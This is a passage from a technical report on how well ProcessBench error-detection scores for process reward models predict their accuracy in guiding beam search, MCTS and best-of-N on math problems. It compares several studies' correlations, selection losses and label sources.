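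None of these six values can be statistically significant, because four items have only 24 possible orders and even a perfect match has a two-sided p-value of 0.08. The −0.60 therefore does not show that higher benchmark scores make beam search worse. Still, given that value, the 0.54 for all six PRMs does not support using the benchmark to choose among the strong ones.

Rankings are generally less stable when models have similar scores. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, shows mathematically that as two independent benchmarks grow, the remaining disagreement between their rankings depends on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests predictions about changes in companies, provides an example. Its ranking of 12 models had a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, but the model ranked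 second on the benchmark came fifth on the real changes, where the models ranked fourth to eighth had nearly equal scores.

Near-ties could explain the reshuffling with Qwen, where the four stronger PRMs are within 1.2 points of each other under MCTS and 1.8 under beam search. They are a weaker explanation for Mistral, where the same four span 6.2 points under beam search. On the benchmark, the four span 31 points.

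### The accuracy lost by choosing the benchmark leader

A correlation counts every PRM, but a developer normally deploys just one. Selection loss measures what that choice costs:

selection loss = highest search accuracy among the candidates − search accuracy of the PRM with the best benchmark score

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is the benchmark leader in every row below. The last column gives the average accuracy of all six PRMs, which is what a developer could expect from picking one at random.

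| Policy model and method | Best accuracy | Benchmark leader's accuracy | Selection loss | Average of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, best-of-8 | 49.6 | 48.0 | 1.6 | 45.4 |
| Mistral, MCTS | 54.2 | 51.2 | 3.0 | 48.5 |
| Mistral, beam search | 53.2 | 49.0 | 4.2 | 47.4 |
| Qwen, best-of-8 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 0 | 80.1 |
| Qwen, MCTS | 82.8 | 82.8 | 0 | 80.3 |
| Qwen, beam search | 82.2 | 81.2 | 1.0 | 80.7 |

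The PRM that scored highest on the benchmark beat the average every time, so using the benchmark was better than choosing at random. For beam search with Mistral, it was only 1.6 points above the average, while the best PRM was 5.8 points above. With Qwen, the benchmark's top PRM was the best choice or within a point of it.

A benchmark can have similar correlations in two settings but very different selection losses. The correlation for MCTS with Mistral, 0.78, is not far below the 0.83 for beam search with Qwen, but the loss is three times as large. This is partly because the PRMs differ much more in accuracy with Mistral, so choosing the wrong one loses more accuracy.

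Some of this loss is probably due to chance. On 500 problems, the standard error of an accuracy is about 2.2 points near 50% and 1.8 points near 80%. Selection loss can never be negative, and it compares the benchmark leader with whichever PRM scored highest in search, which may have done so partly by chance. If all six PRMs were equally good with Mistral and their errors were independent, the average apparent loss would still be about 2.8 points. The effect of chance is likely smaller than that, because all six PRMs were tested on the same 500 problems and a hard problem lowers every score. Even so, losses of 3.0 and 4.2 points are too small to rule out chance.

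A better test compares two PRMs problem by problem. The 4.2-point loss means that search with Skywork-PRM-7B solved 21 more problems than search with the benchmark leader. That lead would be significant at the 5% level if the two runs had different outcomes on fewer than about 115 problems, but not if they differed on 200. For the 15-problem gap under MCTS, the limit is about 58. The table gives only totals, so we can't tell from it how many outcomes differed. Reporting results for each problem would make the experiment much more informative without any extra computation. In *JevBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make probabilistic decisions, a paired comparison of this kind separated 172 of 210 pairs of models, while checking for overlapping intervals separated only 153.

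The table also shows how well best-of-8, which takes less compute than a full search test, would have worked for choosing a PRM. With Mistral, a developer who picked the PRM with the highest best-of-8 accuracy would have chosen Skywork-PRM-7B, for a selection loss of zero under both MCTS and beam search. With Qwen, the developer would have chosen Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the same model as with the benchmark, for the same losses of 0 under MCTS and 1.0 under beam search. The correlations between best-of-8 and search accuracy are 0.96 for MCTS and 0.99 for beam search with Mistral, and 1.00 and 0.60 with Qwen (n = 6 for each correlation).

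These figures probably slightly overstate how well best-of-8 predicts search results. Best-of-8 used the same 500 problems as the searches, so a PRM that happened to suit them would do well in both, whereas a developer would test on one set of problems and deploy on another. Still, the gap for Mistral under beam search is large, with 0.99 for best-of-8 and 0.54 for the benchmark.

### The case of Skywork-PRM-7B

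Liu and colleagues base their warning about benchmark scores mainly on Skywork-PRM-7B. It ranks third of six on the benchmark, 30 points behind the leader. But it ranks first in four of the six tests: all three with Mistral, and beam search with Qwen. It ranks fourth in the other two tests with Qwen.

The three wins with Mistral are more convincing than the one with Qwen. The Qwen lead is 1.0 point, or five problems, which could easily be chance. The Mistral leads over the runner-up range from 1.6 to 3.0 points, and their consistent direction makes luck less likely, though all three runs used the same problems and policy model.

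The comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K is stronger evidence. It scores 19 points higher than Skywork-PRM-7B on the benchmark, but with Mistral, Skywork-PRM-7B beats it by 5.4 points in best-of-8, 4.6 in MCTS and 6.2 in beam search. The beam search gap just reaches significance at the 5% level even if we treat the two runs as independent, but it is the largest reversal in the table and therefore the most likely to be partly due to luck. The smaller Skywork model also beats Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K in best-of-8 and beam search with Mistral, and ties with it in MCTS, so the pattern doesn't depend on one PRM. The underlying language model isn't an obvious explanation either, since all three PRMs are based on Qwen2.5-Math models.

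Skywork-PRM-7B has a low F1 score on ProcessBench mostly because it flags errors in correct solutions. On the MATH solutions, Zheng and colleagues found that it accepted only 69.2% of the correct ones, compared with 90.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K. The gap was smaller on flawed solutions, where Skywork-PRM-7B located the error in 43.8% and the Qwen model in 48.0%.

The threshold chosen on GSM8K is not the main cause, since choosing the best threshold for MATH raises the F1 score only from 53.6 to 54.4. No single threshold on this PRM's scores separates good steps from bad ones very well across all the solutions. But beam search only compares candidates for the same problem, so a PRM whose scores are generally lower on some problems than on others could do badly with a single threshold and still pick the right candidates. This is a guess about Skywork-PRM-7B, since neither experiment measured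 it.

### Benchmark scores that differ from the published ones

The benchmark scores in Liu and colleagues' results don't match the published F1 scores for the MATH part of ProcessBench. The published scores below are from Zheng and colleagues, except the one for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is from another part of Liu and colleagues' survey.

| PRM | Score in the experiment | Published F1 on MATH | Difference |
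|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 23.4 | 29.5 | −6.1 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 36.5 | 33.4 | +3.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 45.9 | 48.0 | −2.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 47.2 | 53.6 | −6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 66.5 | 62.6 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 77.1 | 77.6 | −0.5 |

Liu and colleagues call their column "ProcessBench-MATH500", so they may have scored only the solutions to problems that are also in MATH500. A different threshold could also have changed the scores. The two columns still rank the PRMs in the same order, so using either gives the same Spearman correlations and selection losses.

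The gaps between models do change. In the experiment, the two Skywork models are 1.3 points apart and Skywork-PRM-7B trails the leader by 30 points. In the published scores, those gaps are 5.6 and 24 points. The straight lines that Liu and colleagues fit to their results depend on these gaps. Scores for the same PRM also differ by up to six points, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between ProcessBench scores from different papers.

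### What one dataset and single runs leave unsettled

The benchmark solutions and the search problems both come from MATH, which probably makes this a favourable test of the benchmark. The benchmark has much less in common with answering chemistry questions or writing code, tasks for which a developer might rely on the same score. Cinquin and colleagues found that a PRM's scores tracked correctness consistently better on problems like those in its training data than on unfamiliar ones. On other subjects, the correlations could well be lower, and the PRMs could rank differently.

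The experiment also ran each search method at only one small size, with a beam of four or four simulation paths, so it doesn't show whether Skywork-PRM-7B would keep its lead with Mistral if the search considered many more candidates. Both policy models have about 7 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already solves about four in five of these problems with any of the PRMs, which leaves little room for a better PRM to raise the score. Harder problems would separate the PRMs more clearly with a policy model that strong.

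Each accuracy in the table is a single figure, with no spread over repeated runs. Repeating every search with several random seeds would show how much of the order comes from sampling at temperature 0.7, and adding problems would reduce the error from having only 500. Neither change would narrow the intervals around the correlations much, because they are wide mainly due to having only six PRMs. Narrower intervals would require testing more PRMs, preferably strong ones that a developer would seriously consider.

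## What other studies of benchmark scores and search find

Several other studies cover reward models, policy models and search methods that the six-model experiment did not, though none copies its design. The two closest studies compare ProcessBench scores with search accuracy on mathematics problems. The others are less direct evidence because they use a different benchmark, have no step-level benchmark, or never run a search.

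### A curve fitted to seven PRMs

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* covers far more settings than the six-model experiment. The researchers tested seven open PRMs with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, including five that Liu and colleagues used. Their policy models were Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran best-of-N, beam search and diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) on MATH500 and on AIME24, a set of 30 harder competition problems. DVTS divides the budget among separate subtrees and runs a beam search in each, so the search can't keep only continuations of one high-scoring opening. The researchers didn't test MCTS because they considered methods with lookahead inefficient.

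They plotted accuracy on MATH against each PRM's "process supervision abilities" and fitted a curve:

Y = 7.66 × log(X) + 44.31

Y is accuracy in percent. X is probably the PRM's ProcessBench score, since the researchers took it from the paper on the Qwen2.5-Math PRMs, which reports those scores. They don't give the logarithm's base, but a natural logarithm is more plausible. With base 10, the formula would predict only 59% accuracy for a PRM with a score of 75, while majority voting alone reaches 66% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two policy models in their main comparison.

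| Rise in benchmark score | Predicted accuracy (natural log) | Gain (natural log) | Gain (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 60 | 70.4% to 75.7% | 5.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 60 to 75 | 75.7% to 77.4% | 1.7 points | 0.7 points |

On a curve like this, the gain in search accuracy depends only on the ratio between two benchmark scores, so each doubling of the score adds 7.66 × ln 2 = 5.3 points. Going from 60 to 75 adds 1.7 points, or eight or nine problems out of 500, which is less than one standard error of a single accuracy measurement. The one-point ProcessBench lead that Cheng and colleagues called state of the art would add 0.13 points in search, or less than one problem out of 500.

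The curve is too uncertain for predictions this precise. It has at most seven points, and the researchers report no correlation, interval or measure of scatter. Part of the slope could also come from differences between the PRMs other than their ability to find errors. The strongest PRM is by far the largest, and the three weakest build on Mistral or Llama models, while the other four build on Qwen2.5-Math.

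Individual PRMs can also fall far from the curve. Based on the benchmark scores from the six-model experiment, the curve predicts that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B will beat Skywork-PRM-7B by 3.8 points. In that experiment's beam searches, Skywork-PRM-7B instead scored 4.2 points higher with Mistral and 1.0 point higher with Qwen.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* found the opposite order for these two PRMs. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B led by 2.0 to 4.4 points when the system returned the highest-scoring solution, but by only 0.6 to 1.0 points when it chose the answer as weighted best-of-N does. How much a better PRM helps therefore depends partly on how the system picks its final answer.

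### When search does worse than majority voting

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy model, search guided by Math-Shepherd or either RLHFlow PRM did worse than majority voting. These three PRMs have the lowest ProcessBench scores of the seven, between 26.6 and 31.5. Search with the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs improved markedly as the budget grew. As in the six-model experiment, the PRMs to avoid were those with the lowest benchmark scores. The cutoff depends on the policy model, though. Skywork-PRM-1.5B, which scores 36.4, guided search well with Llama but poorly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

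The researchers also found that best-of-N usually beat search when the PRM was Math-Shepherd or an RLHFlow model, while search did better with the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs. Search helped small policy models most, especially on hard problems, but best-of-N worked best at every difficulty level for models with 72 billion parameters. A developer with a policy model that large may have little use for a ranking of PRMs by how well they guide beam search.

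The gains were also smaller with large models. The best configuration beat majority voting by 27.2 points with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (66.2% against 39.0%), but by only 4.6 points with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (91.8% against 87.2%). These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because they come from picking the best of several configurations.

ProcessBench also doesn't measure how long a PRM makes the search run. The two RLHFlow PRMs have nearly the same score (28.4 and 26.6), but with the same policy model and budget, search with the DeepSeek version produced almost twice as many tokens as search with the Mistral version. This is probably because the DeepSeek version was trained on longer solutions, which averaged 333 tokens, compared with 237 for the Mistral version.

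In one problem, the task was to find the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Search with the Mistral version used 890 tokens and produced 660, which contains a 6. Search with the DeepSeek version used 2,419 tokens and produced the right answer, 2220. But longer solutions don't always improve accuracy. Search with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B used more tokens than search with Skywork-PRM-7B and reached nearly the same accuracy. Developers who compare PRMs at a fixed number of candidates should therefore count tokens as well.

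### Seven variants of one PRM

Comparisons between published PRMs can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the backbone, the language model that developers turn into a PRM. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* avoids this problem by training seven variants of its method on the same backbone, Qwen3-4B. The full method, RSP, estimates the chance that each step breaks valid reasoning and the chance that it repairs an earlier error, then combines these into a running probability that the reasoning so far is valid. The other six variants each omit part of the method.

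Every beam search used Qwen3-1.7B as the policy model, kept four paths, and tried eight continuations of each. Beam search accuracy is the average over MATH500 and Gaokao, a set of Chinese exam questions. Best-of-N accuracy is the average over six policy models, including Qwen3-1.7B, and several values of N.

| Variant | ProcessBench | Beam search | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method (RSP) | 65.8 | 72.2 | 74.4 |
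| No repair of earlier errors | 64.5 | 68.9 | 73.6 |
| Uses only the model's state after each step | 64.2 | 70.1 | 73.5 |
| One shared marker for breaks and repairs | 63.5 | 69.7 | 73.5 |
| Final answers don't train earlier steps | 61.8 | 65.5 | 73.9 |
| Trained on step labels only | 58.3 | 59.7 | 72.0 |
| Trained on final answers only | 56.2 | 69.5 | 74.2 |

The rankings by ProcessBench and by beam search agree only partly. Their Spearman correlation, calculated from these scores, is 0.61 (n = 7, 95% interval −0.27 to 0.93). The full method ranks first on both, so choosing by benchmark score would have picked the best one for beam search here.

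ProcessBench scores and beam search results differ most for the variant trained only on final answers. It has the lowest ProcessBench score but beats the variant trained on step labels by 9.8 points in beam search. Sampling error on this many problems is unlikely to explain a gap that large, though retraining the variants could change it. Without the final-answer variant, the correlation rises to 0.83 (n = 6). This suggests ProcessBench is more useful for comparing PRMs trained on similar labels, but the evidence is weak because it comes from removing one variant after seeing the results.

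The same paper reports a similar case for models with different backbones. A Qwen2.5-Math-PRM model scored higher than RSP on ProcessBench overall, but in beam search the 4-billion-parameter RSP model beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in all six settings, by 1.2 to 4.6 points on MATH500 and 5.0 to 10.2 on Gaokao. RSP is the paper's own method, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

The correlation between best-of-N and beam search was also weaker here, at 0.41 (n = 7, −0.49 to 0.89), than in the six-model experiment, where it was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.60 for Qwen. One reason may be that the best-of-N accuracies are all within 2.4 points of each other. Another may be that they are averages over six policy models, while the beam search used only one of the six.

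### Five reward models for web agents

The highest reported correlation comes from outside mathematics, in *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 1,136 pairs of answers to tasks for agents that work with images, such as using a website or planning a trip. General multimodal language models act as the reward models and choose the better answer in each pair. The overall score is the average of the scores for perception, planning and safety.

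Men and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict search accuracy on 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, a test in which agents carry out instructions on websites. GPT-4o proposed the actions, and a reward model scored them to guide an A* search. The search keeps a list of unexplored states and always continues from the one with the highest score, so it can return to an earlier branch when the current one scores lower. Without search, the agent completed 34% of the tasks. Across five reward models, the Pearson correlation between benchmark score and search accuracy was 0.981 (p = 0.003).

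The 95% interval, calculated with the usual approximation, runs from 0.73 to nearly 1. This is good evidence of a positive relationship among these five models, but much weaker evidence about choosing between similar models, because the five are far apart. Their overall scores are 61.4 for GPT-4o, 55.3 for Qwen2-VL-72B, 53.9 for GPT-4o-mini, 50.4 for Phi-3.5-vision and 49.7 for Qwen2-VL-7B. GPT-4o is clearly the strongest, while the last two score about the same overall as guessing, which would score 50.

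Spacing benchmark scores more widely raises the correlation even if the benchmark is no more precise. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in search accuracy that a straight line accounts for, here 0.981² = 0.96. If the line and the scatter around it stayed the same but the benchmark scores were a quarter as far apart, the variation along the line would shrink by a factor of 16 and the correlation would fall to about 0.78. At a tenth of the spacing, with all five models within 1.2 points, the correlation would be about 0.45.

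With only 100 tasks, each search accuracy also has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so another sample of tasks could give a noticeably different correlation. The experiment used only one policy model, GPT-4o, which was also the reward model with the highest benchmark score, so it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold for another policy model.

### Language models as judges in beam search

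Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, ran beam search with ten judges, which are language models trained to evaluate other models' answers. Their benchmark, JETTS, scores a judge by running the search with it, so it tests search performance directly but takes much more compute than ProcessBench.

At each step, the judge kept the best five of ten candidates. Nine of the ten judges compared candidates in pairs, so ranking ten candidates took 45 comparisons. The study used eight policy models, and the tasks were mathematics and code.

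The score, called normalised helpfulness, shows how much of the possible improvement a judge achieves:

helpfulness = (accuracy with the judge − greedy accuracy) ÷ (best possible accuracy − greedy accuracy)

Greedy accuracy is the policy model's accuracy when it always picks its most likely next token, with no search. If greedy accuracy is 60%, a perfect choice among the candidates would give 80%, and the judge's choices give 64%, the judge's helpfulness is (64 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.2. A negative value means the search did worse than a single greedy answer.

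The best judge in beam search, SFR-Judge 70B, scored 0.138, and three of the ten judges had negative scores. Choosing at random scored −0.139. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 0.195, higher than any judge, although the largest judges have ten times as many parameters. This PRM has a high ProcessBench score and also guided search well, but Zhou and colleagues tested no other PRM, so the result can't show whether ProcessBench ranks PRMs correctly.

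Zhou and colleagues also had each judge choose among ten complete responses. In their published averages, this reranking score has a correlation of 0.89 with beam search helpfulness (n = 10, 0.60 to 0.97). Much of this agreement comes from the three 70B judges, which rank in the top three on both measures. Among the other seven, the correlation is 0.71 (−0.08 to 0.95). Zhou and colleagues recommend evaluating judges with reranking instead of beam search because it takes less compute, except in work specifically on judging steps. Most developers who are choosing a PRM fall under that exception.

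Ordinary judge benchmarks seem to predict search performance less well. In RewardBench, a popular one, a judge chooses between two complete responses. The 8B and 70B versions of Skywork-Critic score about 4 points apart on it, but in beam search the larger one's helpfulness is nearly three times as high (0.132 against 0.046). According to Zhou and colleagues, the likely reason is that the two responses in a RewardBench pair come from different models, so a judge can often pick the better one by its style. In search, all the candidates come from the same policy model, so style helps much less.

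### Choosing between two next steps

*MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 multimodal language models on finding errors and on a task called Reasoning Process Search. In the second task, the model sees the steps so far and two possible next steps, and must pick the correct one. This resembles a single decision in beam search, but no search takes place because the model's choice doesn't affect which steps it sees later.

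Xu and colleagues describe the relationship between error detection and step choice as positive and linear but give no coefficient. The Spearman correlation calculated from their table is 0.60 (n = 12, 0.04 to 0.87). The correlation is 0.48 (−0.13 to 0.83) for finding the first error, the part of the error-detection score that most resembles ProcessBench.

Again, most of the agreement comes from the gap between proprietary and open models. GPT-4o and two Gemini models are the top three on both tasks. Among the nine open models, the correlation is 0.10 (−0.60 to 0.72). Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the highest step-choice score of the nine, 49.4, but scores only 32.0 on error detection. InternVL2.5-8B has the highest error-detection score, 46.8, but scores only 29.7 on step choice, not far above the 25 expected from random answers.

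The models also generally chose the right next step less often later in a solution, but they were no worse at judging whether later steps were correct. A benchmark made of short solutions could therefore miss a weakness that matters in deeper searches.

### Best-of-N results, and all the studies compared

Best-of-N comparisons are weaker evidence about search because the reward model scores only complete solutions. They don't support error-detection benchmarks much more strongly either. For the seven RSP variants, the correlation between ProcessBench and best-of-N accuracy is 0.23 (−0.63 to 0.84). In MPBench, the correlation between error detection and picking the best of five complete solutions is 0.44 (n = 12, −0.18 to 0.81).

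The table lists the studies by how directly they address this report's question, starting with the most direct. Correlations are Spearman's unless marked otherwise. They measure different things, so an average of them would mean little.

| Study | Reward models | Policy models | What the statistic compares | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 6 PRMs | Mistral 7B; Qwen2.5-7B | ProcessBench (MATH) and beam search | 0.54 (−0.48 to 0.94); 0.83 (0.05 to 0.98) |
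| *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* | 7 PRMs | 0.5B to 72B; not stated for the curve | Probably ProcessBench, and accuracy on MATH | Rising curve; no correlation or interval |
| *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* | 7 variants of one PRM | Qwen3-1.7B | ProcessBench and beam search | 0.61 (−0.27 to 0.93) |
| Men and colleagues | 5 multimodal models | GPT-4o | Choice between two answers, and A* search | Pearson 0.98 (0.73 to 1.00) |
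| Zhou and colleagues | 10 judges | 8 models, 6.7B to 72B | Reranking and beam search | 0.89 (0.60 to 0.97) |
| Xu and colleagues | 12 multimodal models | None; fixed steps | Error detection and choice between two steps | 0.60 (0.04 to 0.87) |

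## Why detecting errors differs from ranking next steps

A PRM does well on ProcessBench if it can locate the first wrong step in a finished solution, but it does well in search if the policy model reaches the right answer from the candidates the PRM scores highest. A few small examples, some based on the pen problem, show how a PRM can do one without the other.

### Good rankings that fail a threshold

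Suppose a PRM replaces every score s in the pen example with 0.5 + s/2. The four opening steps, which scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, now score 0.95, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60. Every step scores above 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.5 the PRM accepts every solution. Its accuracy is 100% on correct solutions and 0% on flawed ones, which gives an F1 of 0.

Beam search that ranks candidates by their latest score keeps the same candidates with the new PRM as with the original. If the original always scored the better candidate higher, the new one does too, so it guides beam search perfectly even though its benchmark score is zero. If the search keeps only one path, the PRM only needs to rank next steps from that path correctly, but a wider beam also compares steps from different paths.

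The same is true of any strictly increasing rescaling, meaning one that always keeps a higher score higher. It is also true when the search ranks paths by their minimum score, because the lowest step stays the lowest. But it is not true of products or sums, as two invented comparisons show:

| Rule | Path 1 | Path 2 | Original totals | Totals after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.27 and 0.30 | 0.62 and 0.60 |
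| Sum | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.80 and 1.50 | 1.90 and 2.25 |

The rescaling changes the preferred path in both rows. It raises low scores by the largest proportion, so one bad step lowers a product less. It also makes every extra step add at least 0.5 to a sum, which favours longer paths.

MCTS that backs up averages is sensitive to rescaling too. This rescaling keeps the averages in the same order but halves the gaps between them, and it doesn't change the allowance for neglected branches. Suppose one branch averages 0.8 after two visits and another averages 0.4 after one. With the same allowance as in the earlier MCTS example, their totals are 1.38 and 1.27, so the search follows the first branch. After rescaling, the totals are 1.48 and 1.57, so it follows the second. A nonlinear rescaling can also change the order of the averages. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a higher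 average than two scores of 0.45 (0.50 versus 0.45), but a lower average once each score is replaced by its square root (0.63 versus 0.67).

Tuning the threshold on the benchmark removes the penalty for a uniform rescaling. A threshold of 0.6 gave a perfect F1 on the four pen solutions, and 0.8 does the same for the rescaled scores. Tuning helps less if the PRM's scores are higher on some problems than others. For example, it might give valid steps 0.9 and wrong steps 0.7 on an easy problem, but 0.6 and 0.4 on a hard one. It ranks the steps correctly on both problems, but any threshold up to 0.6 accepts the wrong step on the easy problem, and any higher threshold rejects the valid step on the hard one.

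A threshold on the change in score can solve this. If the previous step was valid in both cases, the wrong step lowers the score by 0.2 on each problem, so one threshold catches both errors. Nikulkov considered several conversions based on differences or ratios between consecutive scores for his PRM, and kept the one with the best F1 on GSM8K. A benchmark score therefore depends partly on how well the evaluator's conversion suits the PRM.

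### Valid steps with different chances of success

Suppose the policy model writes two valid candidates for the next step, and reaches the right answer 20% of the time from the first and 70% of the time from the second. A PRM that had learned correctness labels perfectly would get a perfect score on ProcessBench, but it would give both steps the same score because both are correct. A search that keeps one path would then have to choose between them at random, and would succeed 45% of the time on average. With a PRM that predicted the success rates instead, the search would choose the second step and succeed 70% of the time. However, at a threshold of 0.5, that PRM would wrongly classify the first step as an error.

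*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025), which introduced the Qwen2.5-Math-PRMs, gives a similar reason for thinking that models of future success suit search better than models of correctness. It also reports a small search experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy model. The search sampled eight candidates at each step and kept only the one with the highest score.

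Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 31 points higher than Skywork-PRM-7B on ProcessBench (73.5 versus 42.1), but it guided search only slightly better. Averaged over seven sets of problems, search reached 63.5% with the Qwen PRM and 62.2% with the Skywork PRM. Almost all of that gap comes from one set, the science and mathematics questions in MMLU. On the other six sets, both PRMs average 62.5%.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B did better, with 66.6% over the seven sets, compared with 62.5% for majority voting over eight solutions. These results are consistent with the argument about promise, but the search's inability to go back after a bad choice could also explain them. Zhang and colleagues suggest trying a search that can backtrack.

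### Wrong steps that lead to right answers

The opening "one pen costs 1.50 dollars" is wrong, but the policy model might correct the mistake later. Suppose it reaches the right answer five times in eight from this opening and only three times in eight from the valid fraction step. The search then does better if it keeps the wrong opening. On ProcessBench, a PRM gets credit for this solution only if it rejects that opening.

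In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, removing error repair from RSP lowered its beam search score by 3.3 points and its ProcessBench score by 1.3. Repair may therefore matter more in search, though the two scales aren't directly comparable.

A policy model can also reach the right answer without correcting its mistake. For example, it might write "12 pens − 4 packs = 8 dollars". Subtracting packs from pens makes no sense, but 8 dollars happens to be the right cost, so the final answer of 12 is still correct. ProcessBench labels this solution as flawed, but it counts as a success in search accuracy.

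Of the 2,221 flawed solutions in ProcessBench, 521 (23%) still reach the right answer. In its Omni-MATH subset, the share is 259 out of 759 (34%). The benchmark credits a PRM for rejecting these solutions, even though search would have counted them as successes.

Rejecting a solution that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning lowers search accuracy only if the search then returns a wrong answer. If another candidate reaches the same answer through valid reasoning, a strict PRM can select it without reducing accuracy.

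### Comparing three sources of labels

Zhang and colleagues tested how the source of the labels affects both measures. They trained PRMs from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on three kinds of labels: human labels from PRM800K, judge labels from a language model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) that checked each step, and Monte Carlo labels derived from value estimates based on eight completions per step.

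Zhang and colleagues turned these estimates into yes-or-no labels, counting a step as correct if at least one of the eight completions reached the right answer. This removes most of the information about how promising each step is. Steps with success rates of 0.2 and 0.7 both usually get a positive label, although the weaker one has a 17% chance (0.8⁸) that all eight completions fail.

The table shows ProcessBench F1 and average best-of-8 accuracy over seven problem sets. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated the solutions for best-of-8, which ranked them by the product of their step scores.

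| Training labels | Training samples | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The last three PRMs rank in opposite orders on ProcessBench and best-of-8 accuracy. The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because both PRMs were trained on the same solutions. Judge labels raised the ProcessBench score by 6.4 points and lowered best-of-8 accuracy by 0.6 points.

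However, the reversal on best-of-8 is weak evidence. The human-labelled PRM trails the PRM trained on new Monte Carlo labels by 1.0 point, and about 0.7 of that comes from one problem set, Minerva Math. The human-labelled PRM's result also depends on the scoring rule, rising from 64.9% to 65.6% when the minimum step score is used instead of the product. None of the four PRMs in the table beat majority voting, which reached 66.2%.

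The ProcessBench differences are much larger, and they depend on difficulty. The PRM trained on new Monte Carlo labels beat the human-labelled one on GSM8K (74.0 against 68.2) but did far worse on OlympiadBench (19.4 against 50.7). It accepted only 41.3% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 87.3% for the human-labelled PRM. A PRM that had learned to predict success would be expected to reject many correct solutions to hard problems, since even valid steps often lead to wrong answers there. But the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data, which also has Monte Carlo labels, accepted 93.8% of those correct solutions and located only 7.4% of the errors. Monte Carlo labels can therefore make a PRM either too strict or too lenient.

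Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on the error's location, which was about 40% of the data. Training on this subset matched training on judge labels on ProcessBench. After this filtering, training on yes-or-no labels also worked much better than training on the original success rates, on both ProcessBench and best-of-8.

That last result may be only weak evidence against training on value labels. Each success rate came from only eight completions, so its standard error could be as high as 0.18, and Zhang and colleagues name this noise as one likely cause of the result. They also used best-of-8 for the comparison, which never requires a choice between unfinished solutions.

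### Does best-of-N reward tolerance of flawed reasoning?

Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-N overstates the quality of lenient PRMs. They checked Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solutions with correct answers by hand and found that many contained reasoning errors, more often on harder problems. A PRM that detects those errors gives the solutions low scores, so best-of-N may instead pick a solution whose reasoning looks better but whose answer is wrong. A lenient PRM doesn't penalize the errors, so best-of-N can still pick the flawed solutions and count their answers as correct.

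They also found signs that some PRMs score solutions mainly by the final answer. Math-Shepherd, Skywork-PRM-7B and the two EurusPRM models gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. When a solution's overall score is the minimum or product of its step scores, the lowest step score largely determines it, so these PRMs behave somewhat like ORMs in best-of-N.

They report both ProcessBench and best-of-8 results for 11 PRMs. They don't report a correlation, but the Spearman correlation calculated from their averages is 0.53 (n = 11, 95% interval −0.10 to 0.86). Most of the agreement comes from their own two PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 72B, which rank first and second on both measures. Without those two, the correlation is 0.14 (n = 9, −0.58 to 0.73).

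Part of the disagreement comes from how the step scores are combined. If each PRM uses whichever of the last, minimum and product scores works best for it, the correlation for all 11 PRMs rises to 0.74 (0.26 to 0.93). This figure is somewhat optimistic because the scoring rules were chosen after seeing the results. Still, the increase suggests that a poor scoring rule can make a benchmark look less predictive than it is.

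Good selection among complete solutions evidently doesn't require good error detection. The clearest example is an ORM, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which scored only 38.9 on ProcessBench when Zhang and colleagues had it score each partial solution separately. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, but the two models were almost equal in best-of-8, where the ORM reached 68.9% and the PRM 69.3%.

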